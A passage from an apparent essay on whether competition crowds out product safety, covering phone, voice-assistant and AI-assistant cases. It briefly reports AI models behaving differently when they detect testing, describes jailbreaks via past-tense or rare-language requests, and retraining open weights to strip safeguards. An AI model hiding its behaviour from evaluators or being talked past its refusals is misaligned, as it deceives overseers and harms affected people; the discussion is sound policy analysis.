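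No public inquiry established the cause. The fullest explanation came from Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of internet services, and was more about testing than time. Cue said the maps were "pretty darn good" around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, so the problem was not obvious to the people who worked there (Reisinger, 2016, *This Apple Exec Opens Up About the Differences Between Cook and Jobs*). Apple had no way to test the app with large numbers of users before the launch. Cue also admitted that the company had underestimated the work and given it to a small, isolated team (TechRadar, *Apple admits to being 'embarrassed' by early Maps*).

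The claim that Apple hurried because of Google comes from press reports with unnamed sources. The technology site AllThingsD reported that the two companies had fallen out over spoken directions, which Android phones had and iPhones did not. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Google wanted more control over the app in return, and Apple refused. A copy of the AllThingsD report, posted online as *And now you know the rest of the story*, says that Apple then "fast-tracked" its own maps. In IBTimes UK's *Apple Left Google A Year Before Maps Contract Ended*, the mapping expert Max Canty said that Apple had clearly rushed the app to launch it with the new phone, but he was judging from outside the company.

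Gruber (2012), a writer who follows Apple closely, explained the date more convincingly. Apple's contract with Google had about a year left and would have expired halfway through the life of iOS 6. Apple makes large changes only in its yearly releases. If it had kept Google's maps in 2012, it would have had to accept whatever terms Google offered in 2013 or replace the maps between yearly releases. Gruber also pointed out that Apple had bought its first mapping company in July 2009, so it had been preparing for three years.

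Rivalry with Google therefore explains why Apple wanted its own maps and why delaying them another year would have hurt it. Another year might not have fixed the app, though. If Apple had kept testing in secret, mostly near its headquarters, it would probably have kept missing errors elsewhere. Companies test in secret partly because public testing would show the product to competitors, so competition can reduce testing even when a company has plenty of time.

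Customers immediately noticed faults in the maps that Apple had missed. Cue said that the failure of Maps was the reason Apple later let the public try test versions of iOS. Apple also relied on being able to fix the product after release. In its first response to the complaints, it said that the service would improve as more people used it.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, a few weeks before Apple released its next iPhone. Some of the phones caught fire. Samsung recalled the model and supplied replacements, but some of those caught fire too, and in October it withdrew the phone altogether.

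Samsung (2017) presented its findings the following January, together with three outside firms. The phones had batteries from two suppliers, and each type had a different fault. *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation* reports that 700 employees tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. The outside firms agreed that the batteries caused the fires. One of those firms, Exponent (2017), worked on Samsung's behalf, so the inquiry was not fully independent, but nobody has produced a better explanation.

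The investigators identified what was wrong with the batteries, but not why Samsung sold phones that contained them. Press reports in 2016 claimed that Samsung had pushed its suppliers to meet an early launch date because it expected a dull iPhone that year and saw a chance to win customers. The findings neither confirm nor rule this out. Samsung had also launched the previous Note in August, so the date alone is not evidence that it rushed.

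The findings include one rush, by the second supplier, which introduced its fault while hurrying to meet demand. Much of that demand came from the recall, because Samsung needed safe batteries for millions of replacement phones. The hurry was therefore largely a result of the first battery's failure, whatever caused that failure.

Two of the argument's premises were false in this case. Samsung could not fix a battery with a software patch, and it bore most of the cost of the damage itself, which ran to billions of dollars. If Samsung had understood the risk, it would have had strong reason to wait, even with Apple about to launch a phone. Samsung most likely did not know about the faults. Pressure to launch could still have contributed by leaving less time to find them, but nobody has shown that it did.

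### Encryption by default

Encryption scrambles the contents of a phone so that a thief or a police officer cannot read them without the passcode. In September 2014 Apple announced that it could no longer extract most data from locked phones running iOS 8, even with a warrant, because it did not hold the keys. A day later Google said that the next version of Android would encrypt new phones by default. Android had offered encryption since 2011, but it was off by default and few owners turned it on.

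Both announcements came after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how much data the agency collected from large technology companies. Those companies had been trying to win back customers' trust ever since. Google can hardly have designed its change in a day, so Apple's announcement probably affected when Google announced the change more than what the change was. Governments objected to such changes. The FBI's director, for example, criticised both companies for putting evidence out of the police's reach.

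Apple could carry out its decision on every phone that ran iOS 8. Google could not, because many Android phones had chips that encrypted data slowly, and buyers would have noticed the slowdown long before the encryption. In early 2015 Google reduced the requirement to a recommendation. It restored the requirement for faster phones later that year and extended it to all new Android phones in 2019. Competition may have helped produce two similar promises within days of each other, but because responsibility for Android phones was divided, Google's promise was fully carried out about five years after Apple's.

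### Protection against memory attacks

Buffer overflows, which troubled browser makers in the 1990s, are still among the most useful flaws for attackers. Newer phone chips can stop many of them through memory tagging. The chip gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and stores the same tag in the address the program uses for that block. If the program uses an address whose tag doesn't match the block's, as happens when data spill into a neighbouring block, the chip stops it. An attacker guessing a tag at random has a one in 16 chance of success, and each failure may crash the program and reveal the attack.

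Arm, whose designs most phone chips follow, published the method before any phone maker used it. Google sold the first phone with it, the Pixel 8, in 2023, but left it off by default. Apple turned on its own version for everyone who bought an iPhone 17 in 2025, and compared the design favourably with Google's in its announcement.

No regulator or single scandal forced the change, although years of reports about spyware on the phones of journalists and politicians had made such attacks well known. Google moved first and Apple went further, as one would expect if rivalry were raising standards. But Apple said it had worked on the design for about five years, so it must have started long before the Pixel 8 appeared. The two companies may instead have been responding to the same attackers.

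### Apple's rule on browser engines

A browser engine is the part of a browser that runs a page's code and draws the result on the screen. Apple has long required every browser on the iPhone to use its own engine, WebKit. Chrome on an iPhone is therefore Google's menus and services around Apple's engine, and Google cannot bring its own method of isolating pages to the phone. (European law has since made Apple allow other engines in the European Union.)

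Apple defends the rule as a safety measure. A browser engine runs unfamiliar code from every site a person visits, so Apple wants to control it closely. One update to WebKit also repairs every browser on the phone. This is a real advantage, because it avoids the gap between the first and last patches for a flaw that several browsers share.

Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns against the rule, argues that it makes people less safe. On other systems, someone who hears of a serious flaw in their browser can switch to a different one until the patch arrives. On an iPhone, every browser has the same flaw, and the patch comes only with an update to the whole operating system. The group compares this to the years when Microsoft tied Internet Explorer to Windows.

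The option to switch for a few days probably protects few people, because most never hear about a particular flaw. The loss of competition between engines matters more. *The Attack of the Clones* found that, on computers, Google usually patched flaws shared by Chrome and Safari sooner than Apple did, even though WebKit was Apple's own project. A company whose engine has no rivals on its phones has less reason to patch quickly. Apple still has to compete with Android phones, but people rarely choose a phone for its browser engine.

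A simple comparison of iPhones with Android phones cannot settle the matter, because they differ in many other ways. The Nexus figures suggest that phones are safer when one company is responsible for updates from start to finish, which supports having one responsible company for each product. That is a good reason to trust Apple with the iPhone's operating system, but it only weakly supports Apple's ban on other browser engines. Google already controls Chrome from writing the code to delivering updates, and Mozilla does the same with Firefox. Apple's rule takes that control away from them and makes them depend on Apple for their most important fixes, much as Android phone makers depend on Google.

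### From three years of updates to seven

In the years after Stagefright, phone makers gradually promised longer support. By April 2022 Samsung was offering up to five years of security updates on some phones. Its security business, Samsung Knox (2022), said business customers had asked for these updates because they needed to protect company data for as long as employees kept their phones.

In October 2023 Google promised seven years of updates for the Pixel 8. Samsung, which had been promising five, matched this for its Galaxy S24 in January 2024. The order of events makes this the clearest case of one phone maker raising another's standards. Google sold far fewer phones than Samsung, but reviewers could compare the two promises, and Samsung's five years looked short.

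A few weeks before Google made its promise, Fairphone, a small Dutch company, had promised at least eight years of support. The European Union had already adopted rules on minimum support, and in 2018 the FTC had recommended that makers promise a minimum period and tell buyers how long it was. Regulators can therefore take some of the credit for longer support, but no law required the seven years Google promised.

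Apple had often supported iPhones for that long without promising to. It first committed to a minimum support period, five years, in 2024, when a British law required it to publish one. Competition had not led Apple to make such a promise, perhaps because its customers already expected long support.

Phone buyers can now compare how many years of support each company offers, which was once hidden, so companies compete on it. Buyers still can't easily compare how quickly each fix arrives. In 2026 Samsung publishes monthly updates for its main flagship models but warns that delivery varies by region and model, and that some patches from chip makers come in a later month's update.

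Security repairs are slow to reach even Google's own phones. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) followed repairs from Linux to the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. In the eight cases where a repair reached the phone during the study, it took a median of 181 days. The sample is small, and the median leaves out repairs that had not yet arrived. No outside phone maker caused these delays, since Google is responsible for both Android and the Pixel. Google has promised the Pixel 8 seven years of updates, until 2030, but a phone with such a promise can still wait six months for a repair that Linux programmers have already published.

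## Hidden quality: voice assistants and their recordings

Phone buyers can compare promises of updates, but buyers of voice assistants had almost no such information. The owner of a smart speaker could tell whether it answered correctly, but not whether an employee later listened to the recording or which company had written the program that answered. If hidden quality leads competing companies to neglect safety, the effect should be easy to find in voice assistants.

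### Cheap speakers and a race for apps

Siri came first, but Amazon started the competition over voice assistants for the home with the Echo in 2014. Google released its own assistant and speaker two years later. Truthdig's *Is Your Smart Speaker Listening In on You?* cites a 2019 report that put the Echo's share of the smart speaker market at 61 percent and Google Home's at 24 percent.

According to McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022), Amazon priced the Echo at cost and hoped that owners would use Alexa to shop. Instead, they mostly used it to set alarms and check the weather. Slashdot's *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure includes Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells, so nobody outside the company knows how much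 Alexa lost. Still, a company accepts such losses only if it expects the users it wins to stay and eventually pay, which is the lasting-lead premise.

Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. It calls their voice apps "skills", while Google called the apps for its assistant "actions". Network effects gave Amazon good reason to add skills quickly, and in 2019 it reported 80,000 of them.

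Amazon also kept making Alexa skills easier to start. At first, owners had to enable each one in an app or on Amazon's website. From 2016 they could do it by voice, and from mid-2017 Alexa enabled a skill automatically when someone said its name. This was convenient, but it meant people no longer saw the page showing the developer's name, the reviews and any privacy policy.

### How Amazon and Google approved voice apps

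A phone app runs on the phone, so the app store can inspect its code. A skill's code usually runs on a server that the developer controls, and Amazon's reviewers never see it. Approval worked roughly as follows:

1. The developer registered the skill's name, the phrases it would understand and the kinds of information it could accept, and filled in a form about privacy and children.
2. Amazon checked these against its rules and tried the skill out by voice.
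3. If the skill passed, Amazon listed it in the store.
4. The developer needed new approval to change the registered phrases, but could change the code on the server at any time without telling Amazon.

Google's process was similar. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) says that certification on these platforms seems intractable because of how the companies built them, but that the existing checks also fell well short of what was possible. The design benefited developers, who could keep their code secret and update it as often as they liked. Anderson's point about platforms courting developers therefore applies to voice assistants as well as to Windows.

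### Experiments with rule-breaking apps

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested the checks by submitting apps that were each designed to violate one of 55 policies, for example by carrying advertisements, promoting hate speech or asking children for their full names. They ran the experiment from April 2019 to July 2020 and removed the offending content as soon as an app was approved.

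| | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100 percent) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100 percent) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52 percent) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24 percent) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 skills on the first attempt. The researchers added a counter to the 41 it rejected, so that the forbidden response came up only after several sessions, and resubmitted them. All eventually passed. The same method did not get 233 of the Google actions approved.

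Amazon's reviewers usually listened to fewer than three of a skill's responses and relied heavily on what developers declared about themselves. When one children's skill asked for full names, the tester supplied them and still approved the skill. The researchers also submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from one account in ten minutes, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

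In January 2020, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected the details of 90,194 different Alexa skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries for *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021). Only 24.2 percent of the listings linked to a privacy policy. In the American store, 9,948 skills had the same spoken name as at least one other skill. A person who asked for "space facts" could get any of 81 skills, and Amazon did not disclose how Alexa chose among them.

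They also published their own skills. Amazon let them register as "Microsoft", "Samsung" and "Ring" (a company Amazon owns), but a reviewer stopped them when they tried "Philips". After Amazon approved one of their skills, a trip planner, they changed the code on their server so that the skill asked users for a phone number, and Amazon did not notice. Alexa reads every skill's answers in the same voice, so a user might well have thought that Amazon was asking.

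However, Lentzsch and colleagues found no substantial malicious use of look-alike names. Developers who copied a name were often copying their own, to improve the chance that Alexa would pick one of their skills. But the researchers found 166 skills that asked aloud for personal information that Amazon's permission system is supposed to protect, and 99 of those had no privacy policy. Weak checks may have done less harm than the experiments suggest, perhaps because attacking people through a speaker was not very profitable. But a survey of store pages would miss a skill that turned malicious after approval.

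### Why Google was stricter

Google rejected most of the rule-breaking apps, even though it had the smaller share of the market and so, according to the crowding-out argument, more reason to approve them. It also required every action to have a distinct name and a privacy policy, and limited each developer account to 12 projects. Amazon had none of these rules.

Strictness probably made Google's catalogue smaller. In July 2020 it offered 114 actions for children, compared with Amazon's 3,401 skills, and Cheng and colleagues thought tighter certification might be one reason. They found one action that broke the rules among the 114, and 31 skills among 755 on Alexa. (The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they picked Alexa skills that seemed likely to have problems.)

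Two companies are too few to show how competition affects standards. Google had run a large Android app store since 2008 and may simply have had better reviewers. But the comparison shows that the company under more pressure doesn't always have lower standards.

Users don't seem to have rewarded Google for its caution. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 102 Google Assistant users and 101 Alexa users. They found that 90 percent of the Google users trusted Google to detect inappropriate content, while 71 percent of the Alexa users trusted Amazon to do so. Google users had more reason for their trust, but both groups trusted the companies far too much, since Google had approved 39 percent of the rule-breaking actions and Amazon had approved all of the rule-breaking skills. More than nine in ten people in each group expected the company to reject harmful apps before publishing them. Only about one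 in ten were sure what personal data the apps they used could collect.

### The people who listened

Speech recognition improves when people listen to recordings and correct the computer's transcripts. Amazon, Google and Apple had staff or contractors do this, and few of their customers knew.

On 10 April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people around the world were listening to Alexa recordings, as Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* recounts. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained recordings from Google Assistant, some of which began when no one had said the wake words. Later that month an Apple contractor told the Guardian that reviewers regularly heard drug deals, medical details and people having sex.

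According to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), the company's reviewers heard less than 0.2 percent of requests. At 0.2 percent, someone who made ten requests a day would have about seven reviewed each year.

Three very similar practices led to three different policies:

| Company | First response | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Suspended review worldwide within about a week of the Guardian's report | Keeps no audio and reviews none unless the user opts in |
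| Google | Suspended review worldwide by early August | Keeps audio for review only if the user opts in |
| Amazon | Offered an opt-out on 2 August | Review continues unless the user opts out |

Amazon was the first of the three companies to be exposed, but it acted last, almost four months after Bloomberg's report, and made the smallest change. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised a report that Amazon had considered automatically opting everyone out of human review but decided against it because the review was "critically important" to improving Alexa.

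That reason suggests that safety could require companies to give up product quality as well as time. Users notice better speech recognition at once, and companies used recordings from people's homes to improve it. Customers of a company that collected fewer recordings would have noticed that its assistant was worse but could not have observed the added privacy.

### The cases and what they cost

Regulators and private lawyers pursued all three companies for years. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and of failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. The FTC noted that children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa, and one of its directors said Amazon had "sacrificed privacy for profits". According to the HIPAA Journal, the complaint also alleged that 30,000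 employees had access to Alexa recordings and that about half of them had no business reason for it. Amazon disputed the charges but paid $25 million and agreed not to train its products on data that users had asked it to delete.

The fine was about a thousandth of what Amazon's devices business had lost in five years. The ban on using the data probably mattered more, because it took away part of what Amazon gained by keeping the recordings.

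Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri had recorded people who never said "Hey Siri", and a judge gave final approval in October 2025. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed to delete the individual recordings it had collected before October 2019, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*. (The same page equates the payment to about two days of Apple's profit. Apple earned roughly $94 billion in its 2024 financial year, so nine hours is closer.)

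Google settled a similar case for $68 million, and a judge approved the settlement on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that people who bought Google's devices can expect $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations the assistant recorded by mistake can expect $2 to $10. Google also denied wrongdoing.

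Amazon fought its case and has mostly done better. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and is wrong about once in a million checks, so it wakes by mistake two or three times a month. Amazon had declined to call this "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience it.

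The court nevertheless rejected the customers' main consumer protection claim. Amazon had disclosed that false wakes occur. Where its disclosures might have misled people, the plaintiffs could not show that this caused their losses, because they offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures. Hardly anyone reads such documents, which is a large part of why privacy is a hidden quality. The ruling therefore makes it hard for customers to hold a company liable for what they failed to notice. The plaintiffs have asked the judge to reconsider, and Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2026) reports that Amazon opposed the request in May.

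Some of the plaintiffs had never registered an Alexa device but lived with someone who had. Their situation is an example of harm to others, because Amazon could not lose them as customers over a speaker they had not chosen.

### Lost customers or fear of regulators

The evidence that regulators mattered is strongest in Google's case. Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened proceedings to stop human review for three months, the longest period that European law allowed him. Google then promised to suspend the reviews across the European Union, "preempting a legal order", in the words of The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019). Google gave a slightly different account in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, writing that it had paused the reviews globally as soon as it learned of the concerns. Even if Google's account is right,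 the leak came before the regulator's action, and the regulator made it harder for Google to resume the reviews quietly.

Apple seems to have acted mainly to protect its reputation. It had spent years telling customers that privacy was a human right, and its apology repeated the phrase. Reisinger (2019), in *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default*, wrote that Apple had turned another controversy into a "Marketing Moment". Apple's apparent motive fits Klein and Leffler's point about companies with many products, since an iPhone owner who felt deceived about Siri might stop believing Apple about everything else.

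There is little sign that customers left. Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices by 2023, according to SmartHouse's *Amazon Has Been Losing Billions For Nearly A Decade Flogging Hardware Devices*, though cumulative sales don't show how many people stopped using theirs. Customers also had no obvious alternative in the summer of 2019, because all three big assistants had human reviewers, so competition could not discourage the practice. Competition began to have an effect only after the press had exposed the practice, when Apple and then Google offered stricter defaults than Amazon's.

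### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would use people's personal information and operate apps for them. On 7 March 2025 it postponed these features, saying "It's going to take us longer than we thought" (TechRadar, *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*).

Apple gave no further reason in public, but Bloomberg obtained an account of an internal meeting, and Simon Willison (2025) quoted the account on his blog. Apple's Siri chief, Robby Walker, told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time and that the features weren't ready for the public "even though our competitors might have launched them".

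This is a counterexample. Apple knew it was behind and still held back an unreliable product. An assistant that fails between a fifth and a third of the time is annoying when it reports the weather, but could do serious damage when it sends messages or changes files.

But two of the argument's premises did not hold here. Users would have noticed failures at that rate on the first day, so quality was not hidden. Waiting also cost Apple little money, because it earns its money from phones and few people choose a phone for its assistant. Microsoft was in much the same position when it delayed Windows 98.

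Competition may have hurried the announcement instead. John Gruber, in an essay that Willison also quoted, thought the delay forgivable but called it a fiasco that Apple had "pitched a story that wasn't true". Customers sued, and MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million, or up to $95 for each eligible iPhone owner. The final hearing is set for 24 February 2027. The settlement for promoting a feature too early is more than two and a half times what Apple paid over the recordings. Buyers can prove that a promised feature never arrived much more easily than they can prove what a microphone overheard.

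### How much rivalry explains

A lack of money can't explain Alexa's safety problems before 2022. An extra hour of testing for each of 90,000 skills, at $50 an hour, would have cost Amazon $4.5 million, when its devices business was losing about $5 billion a year. Amazon had the money but could expect almost no return from better checks, because the users a safer skill store would have kept brought in very little. It therefore had little of the future profit that, in Klein and Leffler's model, gives companies a reason to maintain quality.

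Competition for users probably explains some of the weakness in Amazon's app approval. Amazon wanted a large catalogue and willing developers, and thorough checks would have meant fewer apps and put developers off. If Google and Apple had not been trying to catch up, Amazon might have accepted slower growth. But Google's checks were stricter, which suggests that Amazon could have checked apps more carefully despite the competition.

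Competition explains much less about why companies used the recordings. Apple earned plenty from its phones and sold relatively few speakers, yet its contractors listened to customers' recordings without the customers' knowledge, as Amazon's did. Any company that wanted its assistant to understand speech had a use for the recordings, whether or not it had competitors.

Amazon's newest assistant, Alexa+, supports this reading. Amazon announced it in February 2025, with a subscription price for people who aren't Prime members. The next month, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of a few Echo models in the United States keep their recordings from being sent to the company, saying that its generative AI features needed the processing power of its own servers. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save the recordings, but they have less control than they did before Alexa had a price.

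## How far AI assistants resemble the earlier platforms

Alexa+ competes with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the AI assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All four run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, act on a user's behalf. Like browsers and phones, these assistants are platforms, because other companies build products on the same models. But some of the five premises of the crowding-out argument fit them better than others, and companies compete over AI for several reasons that have little to do with consumers.

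### Faults that the makers cannot see either

Users can tell immediately that an assistant is slow, but they can't tell whether it will give someone else dangerous medical advice, and often the company can't either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and that tests before release often fail to predict what it does in real use. Some models now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

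In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Users notice warmth immediately, so a company could win users by making its assistant warmer but less safe, and its customers wouldn't notice the harm, nor would its own tests detect it.

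AI developers still know far more than outsiders do about their training data, the problems they met and the results of their internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. For browsers, outside organisations could at least record when a company learned of a flaw and when it released the patch. The hidden-quality premise is therefore probably truer of AI assistants than of any earlier platform. It also applies differently, because Akerlof's car seller knows which cars are lemons, while an AI company may be unable to take a danger into account because it hasn't found it, as happened to Samsung with the Galaxy Note 7.

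### Early users and how long they stay

ChatGPT had a lead like the one Netscape once had. Its share of users first fell below half in March 2026, according to the research company Sensor Tower (2026). By May it had 46.4 percent of users, against 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures in eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*.

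ChatGPT's share of visits to the assistants' websites shows the same decline, followed by a partial recovery. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's summary of data from the web analytics company Similarweb, puts ChatGPT at 76.5 percent of visits to the seven largest assistants in February 2025, 53.7 percent in May 2026 and 56.6 percent in October. Gemini rose from 5.6 percent to a peak of 28.6 percent in June 2026, then slipped to 24.7 percent.

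ChatGPT lost share mostly because its rivals grew while its own traffic stayed flat. Its website received between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in every month from July 2025 to October 2026. Many people kept using ChatGPT and added a second assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that one in five AI users used several apps. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) covers a February 2026 survey in which the shares of American adults who had ever used each of seven chatbots add up to 116 percent, so many of them must have used more than one.

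Chan and colleagues explain why people use more than one assistant but rarely used more than one browser. Browsers all do much the same thing, so there is little to gain from using two, whereas a person might prefer one assistant for conversation and another for writing code. A rival can therefore win part of someone's use without persuading them to give up the assistant they already have. Using several assistants also makes it easier to punish a company, because a disappointed user can put the next question to a different one. Some users did punish OpenAI in February 2026, when ChatGPT uninstalls jumped after the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

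The lasting-lead premise therefore looks weaker for AI assistants than for Windows, though not necessarily weaker than it was for Netscape. Google, like Microsoft in the 1990s, can put its product in front of people who already use its other products, and it has built Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome. So far this has not decided the contest. Microsoft has built its own assistant, Copilot, into Windows, yet Copilot received 0.7 percent of web visits in October. (Most people who use it do so inside Windows and Office, which web visits don't count.)

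The companies evidently expect to keep some of the users they win. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), OpenAI spent about nine times as much on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Anthropic nearly thirteen times as much. A company's beliefs about its lead affect how much it hurries, even if they are wrong.

### How concentrated the market is

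The three shares for May 2026 give a concentration index of

0.464² + 0.277² + 0.103² = 0.303

The other assistants had 15.6 percent between them. None had more than 5 percent, according to The American Bazaar, so together they can add at most about 0.008 to the index. That brings it to 0.31, close to the average of 0.309 in Jo's study of browser patches.

The close match means very little because the two sets of shares measure different things. The American Bazaar gives 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower adds up the users of every assistant and counts a person who uses three of them three times. Most people had one main browser, so browser shares involve much less double counting.

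Other ways of measuring the same market produce very different results. The research firm Graphite counted sessions on websites and apps together. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that none of ChatGPT's rivals reached 10 percent of total sessions across six assistants.

| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
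| Users, May 2026 | 46.4 percent | 27.7 percent | 10.3 percent | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6 percent | 24.7 percent | 11.7 percent | 0.40 |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81 percent | under 10 percent | under 10 percent | at least 0.66 |

Part of the gap comes from how much time people spend on each assistant. Sensor Tower estimates that the average user spends about 215 minutes per month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the number of users gives ChatGPT roughly 71 percent of the total time spent on the three. ChatGPT therefore looks close to dominant by time spent, even though the market looks like a three-way contest by number of users.

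A change in one measure of concentration over time is more informative than the level of any of them. The index based on web visits fell from about 0.60 in February 2025 to 0.40 in October 2026. OpenAI has clearly come under more competitive pressure, even if the exact level of concentration is uncertain. Applying Jo's estimate of how concentration affects patch times to AI assistants would be a mistake, because the estimate was fragile even for browsers.

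### Safety work and computing power

Bengio and colleagues state that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Chan and colleagues think companies' positions in AI can change within months, whereas browser makers competed through roughly annual releases. A three-month delay can therefore leave a company with an outdated model, but if leads don't last long, the company may win its users back with its next release.

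Safety work on AI also uses computing power, which browser makers hardly had to consider. AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, develop stronger models and do safety research, so using more chips for safety leaves fewer for the other two. Every answer also costs money to produce, unlike another copy of a browser. If a company has a second program check each answer for dangerous content, the cost of checking grows with the number of answers. The fixed-cost argument from *Sell First, Fix Later* therefore applies to a safer way of training a model, but not to a check that runs on every answer.

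### What it means to repair a model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change it within hours by adding a filter, altering the model's instructions or going back to an earlier version. Every user gets the change at once. This is a great improvement on Android, where repairs had to pass through phone makers and carriers, and on Windows, where many people never installed them. The company can also withdraw the model. *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026.

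It is much harder to be sure that a fix works in a language model than in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a buffer overflow can usually correct the faulty lines. A language model has billions of numerical settings, called weights, and nobody can identify which ones produce a particular bad answer. Developers instead train the model to refuse certain requests, but the training may not cover every way of asking. Researchers have got around such refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense or writing it in a language uncommon in the training data. Bengio and colleagues add that fixes after release disrupt the businesses that rely on a model, and that the measures now available have limited effect.

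Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. These companies can release a safer version later, but they cannot recall the old one, and people who keep it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The premise that a company can repair problems after release is therefore mostly false for these models. That should make a company more careful before release, but only if it expects to bear enough of the harm.

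Some harm is permanent even if the company fixes its product immediately. If an assistant produces a fake sexual image of a real person, the company can block similar requests the same day, but it can't retrieve the copies already in circulation. It also can't take back instructions that have helped someone make a weapon.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The fake image also illustrates harm to others, since its victim may never have used the assistant. Bengio and colleagues treat such harm as a typical market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source, and AI can cause all three kinds.

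Courts might make companies pay for harm, but it is often unclear who should be liable. One company trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third offers the application to customers, and a user types the request. Android phones also involved a chain of companies, but it was at least possible to tell which one had to pass on a software fix next.

The *International AI Safety Report* presents this problem and the pressure to release quickly as separate reasons for underinvestment. It is cautious about both, saying that companies "may face" a trade-off between speed and safety. It cites supporting research, but it is a survey of the field and does not measure how much safety work competition has removed. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far about how well these work over the long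 term. The account is consistent with crowding out, but the history of browsers and phones gives reason not to assume that competition affects every kind of safety work in the same way.

### Companies that build on another company's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines a part of the market where competition could increase safety investment. In his model, one supplier sells access to a language model to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The decisions come in this order:

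1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. The supplier and each firm bargain over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for the same customers.

When a chatbot makes a harmful mistake, the firm using it faces fines or a damaged reputation. The model's supplier bears no direct loss, so it gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

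The supplier's training is less relevant to each firm than the firm's own. If the supplier uses n training examples and a firm adds k, the firm's chatbot is as safe as if it had been trained on k + n^ρ fully relevant examples, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the supplier's 10,000 examples count as much as 100 of the firm's own. Each firm adds enough examples to reach its target, so a firm that wants 500 adds 400. If the supplier uses more examples, the firm adds correspondingly fewer.

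Competition raises the firms' targets above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the firms would earn more if they all agreed to set lower targets. If there are five firms, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, his formulas put each firm's target about 53 percent above the level that maximises total profit. With two firms, the excess is about 15 percent.

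Adding competitors does not necessarily make each product safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 percent, because each sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. Jo's browser model gave a similar result. But the gap between what the firms do and what a cartel would do grows with the number of firms.

The supplier's safety work, by contrast, benefits every firm, but bargaining leaves the supplier with only part of the gain. If ρ is 0.5 and the supplier keeps half the gain and charges a fixed subscription, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, provided the firms still do some of their own. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately. Having more firms as customers helps, because the supplier can earn something from each.

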